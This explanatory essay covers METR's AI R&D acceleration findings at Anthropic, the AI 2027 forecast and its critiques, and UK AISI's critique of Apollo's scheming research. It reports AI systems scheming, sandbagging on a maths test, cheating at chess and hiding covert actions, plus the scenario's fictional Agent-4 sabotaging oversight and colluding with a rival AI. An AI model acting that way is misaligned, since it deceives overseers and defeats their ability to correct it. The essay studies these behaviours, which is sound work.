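Readers have also redrawn the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) plotted only public models, and then only the largest models. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well. This alternative is useful because a jump from building a bigger model happens once, while an acceleration caused by AI could lead to further acceleration. However, dprkay's version still includes some acceleration after the jump, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential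 RSI in 2027*, replies that the jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR added.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, a pace of 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

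In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become to produce a doubling. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for good ideas getting harder to find.

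Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, but this is weak evidence for the calculation because people can misjudge how fast they work. The programmers METR studied felt 20 per cent faster while working 19 per cent slower. The calculation also depends on an uncertain estimate of pace. If the pace were 1.3 instead of 2, the implied productivity would be far lower.

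METR's team had not expected the large acceleration it found, so it is less likely to have read its own views into the data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

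An outsider's ability to check METR's work therefore varies a great deal from one conclusion to the next.

| METR's conclusion | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The graph of test scores, which anyone can redraw or refit |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic removed the reasons |
| Nothing observed so far would stop further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks |
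| The August report understated the acceleration | Anthropic's public wording, but not the private figures behind the 1.97 |

The second and third rows matter most for the future because they bear on whether the acceleration will continue. They are also the rows on which readers have to take METR's word. METR found much of the hidden evidence open to several interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

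The secrecy can serve safety. If Anthropic has found a way to train models faster, publishing the details would help its rivals do the same, which people worried about a race do not want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions information that malicious actors could use. But the same rule protects commercial secrets, and only Anthropic and METR know which reason applies to which redaction. Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. That assessment dealt with whether agents might escape control, which reveals less about how to build a better model.

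In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. More evaluators would reduce reliance on one group's word, provided that some of them look at the same evidence, but they would still need the company's invitation.

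Anthropic had told investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The journalist Kelsey Piper wants Congress to subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, and legislators could have the unredacted evidence examined by people whom neither Anthropic nor METR had chosen.

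## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over its forecasting model

METR's time horizon soon became the main input to *AI 2027*, a forecast that was read far beyond the field. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Its dates were based partly on a mathematical model, and a physicist who read the model's code found serious problems with it.

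### Who wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He had written an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He got many things wrong in it, but he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering.

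His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the think tank RAND; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts as a volunteer. *Introducing AI 2027*, his account of the project, also lists Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic.

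The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. As they worked, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI system, Agent-1, lets its researchers improve their training methods 50 per cent faster than they could without it. A successor triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal that system in February.

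In March OpenBrain gets a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers sped up 30 times. From then on AI systems do most of the research, and each generation arrives sooner than the last. By August they outperform the best human researchers at every part of AI research, and by December they outperform people at every mental task.

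In September, the newest of these systems, Agent-4, is scheming. It quietly sabotages research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds suggestive evidence but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two versions at this decision.

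In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it, and this successor wins the US government's trust and makes a secret bargain with China's misaligned AI. In 2030, the AI system the two AIs design together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another and shut it down. The company returns to a weaker system that has to reason in English, so that people can read its plans. The writers designed this branch to keep humans in control, but they do not recommend it. In this ending, the government still hands half the world's AI computing power to a single project run by a small committee.

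### What a scenario can do

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event, while a scenario describes one way it could happen, in enough detail to reveal problems that a general claim would hide. Someone who writes only that "AI might escape human control" never has to explain who noticed, what they did next or why their response failed. Armed forces run war games of an invasion of Taiwan for the same reason, without expecting any particular version to come true.

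Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to be entirely right. If a story contains 20 independent details and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 per cent. Lifland described this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, so saying that events will not unfold exactly like this is not a criticism. But a vivid story can feel more likely than it is, and a reader who finds each step believable may forget how many steps there are.

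Writing several scenarios reduces that danger. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations published five to show how different assumptions lead to different futures. In one of them, AI progress levels off. *AI 2027* instead follows a single path that splits into two endings.

The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, making it their *modal* year. Their *median*, the year by which they gave even odds, was later because they saw a substantial chance of a long delay. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began, but he moved it to 2028 after the team's modelling. A note explaining the difference went up on the website in November 2025, seven months after launch.

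### The timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. It uses two methods, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own inputs for the second.

The simpler method extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks long enough to imply a superhuman coder. The starting point is March 2025, when the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Nikola Jurkovic set the target at about six weeks of human work. Lifland set it at ten years because he expected real projects to be much harder than METR's tidy tasks.

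The second method, which Lifland preferred, starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. It then adds time for each remaining difference between that test and a real job. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to manage longer tasks, three for large codebases, six for working without automatic feedback, about seven for becoming cheap and fast enough, and roughly nine for everything else. These figures assume the 2024 rate of progress, and the model shortens them as AI speeds up research.

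| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench plus remaining differences | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80 per cent range of overall judgement | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In the middle row, the same method gave dates five years apart depending on whose estimates went into it. FutureSearch thought 2027 was conceivable, and noted in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that its later date was close to what other forecasting crowds expected.

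### Doublings that get shorter

The assumption that critics attacked hardest concerns the shape of METR's trend. If the time horizon doubles at a constant pace, the time needed to reach a target is

time = T × log₂(target / start)

where T is the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5 months. They also gave a 45 and 40 per cent chance respectively to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

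time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 × T, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length around the end of 2028.

| Target | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
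| Ten years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinitely long tasks | no limit | never | 45 months |

Accepting the accelerating curve nearly settles the arrival date, regardless of what AI can do now. Lifland's target is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet on this curve it takes only eight months more to reach. The starting point also has little effect on the most likely date. When one Reddit user changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

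Every version of the model, including the one labelled "exponential", then adds a second acceleration based on the assumption that better AI makes AI research faster.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who later helped get the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey corrected, published a critique almost as long as the forecast's write-up. It mainly criticised the accelerating curve, which titotal thought Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen for weak reasons. They had also given no range of uncertainty for the 10 per cent figure, although the result depended heavily on it.

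One reason was that making an already long task longer may require few extra skills. Somebody who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month one, while going from an hour to a week is a bigger step. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, because models learn from examples and the internet has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. A second reason was that progress had been faster since 2024, though this might have been a single jump. A third was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes public models appear closer together in time than they were, so the underlying progress was slower than the graph suggested. Lifland agreed and withdrew that argument.

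To show how little the past data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to METR's results. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted a time horizon of a few months by then.

The critique also found that parts of the forecast did not do what readers would assume:

- A graph that the team had shared widely as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. Lifland had meant it to give a rough sense of the results.
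- The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters had typed in their own dates.
- Run backwards, the model's formula implied that AI was making research about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30 per cent.

### The reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes and promised to correct the graph. They also had a good answer to titotal's finding that a curve fitted freely to the RE-Bench scores would level off at about their current level. METR's own reference solutions scored twice as high, so that ceiling could not be right.

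They kept their main conclusion. Lifland had already revised the model in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The new version included uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure and allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. It moved his medians to 2029 and 2030 for the two methods but still gave superhuman coders a 25 to 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Without the accelerating curve, the chance would be lower, though still above 10 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that nobody can forecast such a technology from data alone, and that a flawed model open to criticism is better than an unexplained guess.

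Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a mostly grateful response to titotal, considered titotal's demand for a close match to past data too strict in places. Another forum writer, who posted *The practical value of flawed models*, had tried the code before the critique appeared and set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. One reader concluded that the forecast was still evidence of what some well-informed people with good track records expected, but not of what the trends implied.

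That reader seems right, because a model that takes most of its important inputs from its authors' judgement cannot check that judgement, however many simulations they run. Lifland accepted that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust, and a disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". But titotal did not endorse another date, and the objections would apply equally to a confident prediction that superhuman coders are decades away. titotal advised preferring plans that work whether AI comes early or late.

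In December the team announced a further mistake. The formula for AI's effect on research was wrong, so the model overestimated the speed-up on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, with a starting speed of 1.1 and a final speed of 8.5, the model gave 3.1 times normal speed instead of 1.9. The error moved the median date about nine months earlier. Six months before the announcement, titotal had found a symptom of the bug by running the model backwards and getting a strange result. The intended formula would have avoided that result because it never gives a speed below normal.

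### From coding to superintelligence

titotal examined only the road to a superhuman coder. The story's most dramatic claim is what follows, when AI goes from the best coder to a superintelligence in nine months. For each stage, the team estimated how long human researchers would need and then divided by how much AI would speed them up. They thought the whole process could plausibly run five times faster or slower.

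The main difficulty, which growth economists would recognise, is that speeding up one necessary part of a job helps only until the other parts become the limit. AI researchers have to run experiments, which take computing power as well as thought. If waiting for experiments takes up 10 per cent of the work and nothing can shorten it, then infinitely fast thinking makes research only ten times faster. In the scenario, Agent-4 is speeding up research on methods 50 times by September 2027, which requires unavoidable waiting to make up 2 per cent or less of the work.

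The team did allow for this. In the story, the labour of 50,000 superhumanly fast programmers speeds up research only fourfold, because coding is not the only constraint. Later AI systems are supposed to overcome this limit through *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments so well that they need far fewer. Nobody has measured how much better than the best humans an AI system could be at this, so the nine-month figure depends on a guess.

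*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised two more objections. The first was that people have repeatedly listed what AI still lacked, then found further gaps once it had closed those. The second was that the forecast assumed computing power and methods would keep improving exponentially after 2028, at half the earlier rate, when money for ever larger data centres might run out. A reply to the first objection accepted that researchers had once expected a machine that mastered chess to be generally intelligent, but noted that today's tests are much closer to the real work than chess was.

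AI 2027 also describes a separate economy run by robots that doubles in about a year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of world growth above 15 per cent in any year this century. The AI Futures Project compares its robot economy to wartime factories that switched from cars to tanks, and points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But that factory buys its steel, electricity and machine tools from elsewhere, and an economy that copies itself has to make those too.

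Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change how they work. In November 2025 they and three of the scenario's authors published a joint list of what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that a system with that ability would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. So they disagree more about whether superintelligence is coming soon than about what it would do to the world.

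### One leader and one rival

In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and, by the time of the vote, two months ahead of China. These leads allow a committee of ten people to decide the world's future, but they are small enough that six of the ten are afraid to stop.

The first gap, between the top American companies, was already wrong by early 2026, when the team estimated the real gap at no more than two months. If several companies are nearly level, a vote at one of them to slow down would matter much less. The slowdown ending would be harder to reach, because it relies on a single leader whose lead the government can then protect. But everyone would also be less likely to end up depending on one company's AI.

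Some readers worried about the story's effect on politics. One feared it would help people who want to race China, and thought a war between great powers was more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover. The team had anticipated such worries, writing that they hoped their prediction would not come true, and in the story the decision to race ends in human extinction. Still, a reader who remembers only the Chinese spies could come away wanting to race harder.

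Larsen has since argued for the opposite. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### Later dates and a report card

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both old methods in late December 2025. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point.

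The forecasters' views changed less than their model did. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, compared with 2030 for a superhuman coder at publication. In January the AI Futures Project had explained how its forecasts had changed, to correct common misunderstandings. Comparing 2027 with the new medians exaggerates the shift, because the forecasters' overall medians at publication were already 2028 or later.

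In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
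| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| First AI company worth $500bn | June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The bug-fixing score had started at 72 per cent, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated progress, expecting 88 per cent by the end of the year when the best result was 81. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

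The team graded its own predictions and chose the harsher of two methods. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84. Nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which had stayed mostly on track, so the team averaged within each category before combining them and got 58 to 66 per cent. The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

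In the story, the nine-month leap and the run-up to it fill 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, they would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 came true. AI agents appeared, struggled to find a mass market and changed programming first. The team admitted that some of these predictions were easy because they described things already true in April 2025.

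### The scenario's 2026

AI 2027 describes its account of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because it mainly extends existing trends. As of December 2026, that account has a mixed record.

| In the story | In the world |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, AI makes research on methods 1.9 times as fast | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
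| By the end of 2026, AI completes three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability, on a typical run of the model | The best result METR had published by May was about 3 hours |
| In January 2027, tests show that an AI system could hack into servers and copy itself | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 |
| In mid-2026, China starts to merge its AI companies' research | China has not publicly done so |
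| In 2026, the US government mainly buys more AI for defence | In June, it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models |

The first row compares two different quantities. The story's 1.9 is how many times faster AI makes progress on methods, which the team counted as half of all progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate, so AI would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI has raised Anthropic's overall pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic may therefore be slightly ahead of the fictional company in overall speedup, though METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could also be well behind.

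Time horizons looked far behind the scenario. Getting from 3 hours in May to three working weeks by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months. It is odd for research to accelerate on schedule while the ability supposed to drive it lags. Perhaps AI speeds up research well before it can handle long projects alone, or METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high.

Events also became public sooner than in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain hides its best systems, and the public learns of the danger from a leak in October 2027. In 2026, Anthropic publicly admitted that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and more than a thousand AI company employees had already called for a possible slowdown.

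### Right about the trend, or right about the cause

The model's time horizons show how a forecast can get the pace of progress right for the wrong reason. In the 14 months after the model's starting point, the longest 80 per cent horizon METR had measured rose from 15 minutes to about 3.1 hours. The accelerating curve, which titotal attacked, gives 2.9 hours for that date, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later doubling 10 per cent shorter than the one before. That figure excludes any speedup from faster research, and the close match looks like a success for the curve.

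But a curve with a constant doubling time of 3.9 months passes through the same point. Extended to the end of 2028, that curve reaches tasks about five months long, while the accelerating curve reaches infinity. The point itself is also approximate, because METR enlarged its set of tasks during those 14 months.

Little evidence so far supports the idea that each doubling of task length is easier for AI models to master than the last. William Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data found that, at the lengths recent models can manage, each doubling made a task harder by about the same amount, as a constant pace of doubling would require. Lifland expected the effect to be strongest for tasks lasting months or years, where METR has no measurements.

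The scenario's more important mechanism is that AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. METR's work at Anthropic supports this mechanism, which is the part of the scenario that looks more plausible now than when the team published its grades. But the passages Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot rule out other causes, such as a larger model.

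METR's longer tasks may soon help show which of the two curves fits better. By June 2027, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability would be about 32 hours at a constant pace, or about 104 hours on the accelerating curve. If the higher figure is right, researchers will still have to work out whether long tasks were easier than expected or AI had sped up the research.

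## How government-backed scientists have judged claims about scheming and loss of control

In *AI 2027*, humanity's future depends on a safety team that suspects an AI system of scheming but cannot prove it. Researchers at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have reported finding scheming in real systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argued that the methods behind such findings were too weak to support strong claims either way. All twelve worked for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for studying dangerous AI.

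### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first state body of its kind, and several other governments have since set up their own. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025, when ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

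By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, expected about $10 million for 2026. Even spread over ten years, Britain's £360 million would be nearly five times as much per year. The two bodies' purposes have also diverged. In 2025 the US government removed "safety" from its centre's name and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

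Britain's AI Security Institute does both technical and policy work, so it appears in both tables of the field headcount described earlier. Its technical tests cover biology, chemistry and hacking. Policy and strategy staff work alongside the testers, and the institute says it also works with developers and other governments to shape how the world makes AI policy. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so a test result can reach the top of government quickly.

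The institute cannot order companies to do anything and, like METR, depends on them for access. The Star reports that the institute's researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, but that companies do not tell them how the models are trained. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can judge only part of its work.

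### What Apollo tested

Scheming is one way the power-seeking that Carlsmith analysed could begin, and Apollo's early tests measured abilities that scheming would require. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. GPT-4o answered written questions about beliefs well, but did poorly when it had to apply that understanding as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

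In December 2024 Apollo published a more direct test of six models, including GPT-4o. Each model received a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and could use a computer to pursue it. It then found information that its developers wanted something different. Apollo counted it as scheming if the model covertly worked against the developers, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. According to *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a summary of the study, in some runs Apollo added a nudge to the instructions, telling the model that it should achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered.

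With the nudge, five of the six models schemed at least once. The exception was GPT-4o, which was consistent with Apollo's earlier assessment. OpenAI's o1 was generally the most prone to scheme. The chart publisher Voronoi, which presented the results to a wider audience, noted that scheming was not the models' default behaviour.

"At least once" is a low threshold. A model that schemes in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts, and it would then fall in the same category as a model that schemes every time. The count can show that a model is able to scheme, but readers need the rate to judge how worried to be.

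Apollo supplied rates in a follow-up on newer models. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares three settings.

| Setting | What the model is told | What scheming would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | A goal, and that nothing else matters | The model can scheme, though it may only be obeying |
| No nudge | A goal | Some mixture of ability and inclination |
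| No goal (one test only) | Nothing about what to want | An inclination that the model acquired in training |

More capable models schemed more often on average, but the results varied widely. Some newer models schemed significantly more than their predecessors on one task and significantly less on another.

Apollo had also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release, and found such high rates of scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the model even inside the company. The released version schemed about half as often when it was not nudged to, and about as often as before when it was. Apollo has since said it is unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what precautions the company planned, and found it hard to say what the rates in simple invented scenarios imply for real use.

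### Washoe, Koko and Nim

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares researchers who study AI scheming with earlier researchers who thought they were close to talking to animals. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and seemed to have invented a new phrase. In the 1970s Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla, Koko, had learned over 1,000 signs.

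Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded the sessions and counted Nim's signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Most of this behaviour could be explained by Nim signing until somebody gave him what he wanted. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

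Summerfield and colleagues see the same factors in research on scheming. The hypothesis is thrilling, people readily attribute minds to things that act somewhat like them, and most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who expect very capable AI soon. They say that scheming may be possible and that they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They make four criticisms, some of which apply better to Apollo than others.

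### Testing the criticisms against Apollo's design

The scientists' first criticism is that much of the evidence of scheming is anecdotal. Their best example is the often repeated story that GPT-4 hired a freelance worker and deceived him. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Apollo's work is better than this criticism suggests. Apollo ran the same tests on several models, and in its follow-up it reported rates and checked which differences were statistically significant. It also described one dramatic run of an early version of Claude Opus 4, but labelled it the most extreme and added that the model's plan would probably have failed. The criticism is fairer when applied to a separate Apollo note on whether models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo warned that the analysis was less rigorous than a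 published paper, but people cited it widely anyway.

The second complaint is that many studies lack a control condition, a comparison in which the researcher changes only the suspected cause. They instead compare a model with perfect behaviour, which no system achieves, since models also make ordinary mistakes. In one study of AI systems playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to cheat in 74 per cent of games. That is hard to explain as a mistake, but the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may simply be bad moves.

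Apollo did have comparisons. Its runs with and without the nudge differ by only a sentence or two, so they show how much the nudge contributes. In one test, models took a mathematics exam with and without a warning that a high score would stop their developers from deploying them, and they scored lower with the warning. But these comparisons don't rule out the possibility that the models were confused by conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. The model may waver between the two, which nobody would consider dangerous. If models waver just as often between desserts as between obeying and deceiving their developers, the experiments have measured confusion over conflicting instructions.

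That would be valuable to know, though not entirely reassuring. People often give conflicting instructions, and an AI agent that resolves the conflict by deceiving them does harm whatever the cause.

The criticism about theory weakens Apollo's conclusions the most. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody has defined what would count as evidence of scheming rather than of following instructions. If a model is told that nothing matters except its goal and acts accordingly, it is arguably following instructions.

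Apollo Research largely concedes this. It designed the nudge to test ability, assuming that strong instructions would override a model's inclinations. That assumption was wrong, because a model that can scheme may still be disinclined to. A model that schemes 70 per cent of the time is not necessarily better at it than one that schemes 30 per cent. Apollo regards only the setting without any goal as a clean measure of inclination, and just one of its tests had such a setting. Several models in the original study deliberately underperformed even there, which is Apollo's best evidence that models were not only following orders, but one test is a narrow base for a general claim. The results support the 2024 paper's title, which called the models "capable" of scheming, but a test of ability cannot establish the summary's further claim that they "readily engage" in it.

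Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to *mentalistic language*, words that attribute beliefs and intentions to a model. They quote Apollo's statement that models "understand that they are scheming". Apollo based this on the reasoning that models write out before they act, which may not reflect how they reach their answers. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence offstage.

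Apollo could not have known all that the phrase implies. But the actor comparison works only if the model's performance has no real effects, and an AI agent connected to a company's real files can do damage while playing a part. The important question for safety is whether behaviour in an invented scenario predicts behaviour in ordinary use, and researchers can investigate it without deciding whether a model has a mind.

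### Objections to the critique

Apollo did not choose these critics, and the British government paid them, so their paper is more independent than most reviews in this field. They did have a connection to Apollo, because one of the 14 tasks in Apollo's assessment of GPT-4o came from the institute.

Summerfield and colleagues also answered objections they expected from safety researchers, including that a single example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They reply that a tennis player who calls one good serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show cheating. This is right about whether a model is inclined to scheme, but a single clear case can be enough to show that it is able to, which is how Apollo understood its own results.

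Another objection is that waiting for strong evidence of scheming could be fatal, so researchers should accept weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues disagree, arguing that letting the stakes influence how researchers read the data leads to groupthink. Both sides can have most of what they want if they judge the evidence separately from deciding how to respond, because a government can act on a small probability without anyone exaggerating it. For example, a precaution that costs £1 and would prevent a loss of £100 is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent.

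They accept more of the case for working quickly, because AI models change every few months and a study with every possible control might come out after its subject is obsolete. They still think the field has gone too far in favour of speed. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cite on evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review.

The scientists are least convincing on whether a model's ability to scheme matters if it has no inclination to. They argue that a model that can scheme but always obeys is less dangerous because people can tell it what to do, but some people will tell it to do harm. Redwood Research also has good reason to start its work on AI control from ability, because nobody can yet measure inclination reliably.

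### Whether later studies did better

Two months after *Lessons from a Chimp*, OpenAI and Apollo published a joint study that met several of that paper's standards. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) replaces the broad idea of scheming with *covert actions*, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. Other researchers independently built 26 evaluations that differed from the training material and included more than 180 scenarios.

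| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The study has a defined outcome, a comparison before and after one change, and a check that the effect carries over to new situations. Its results also show why scheming is unusually hard to study. Covert actions fell to about a thirtieth of their earlier rate, but training could have made the models more honest or taught them to recognise a test.

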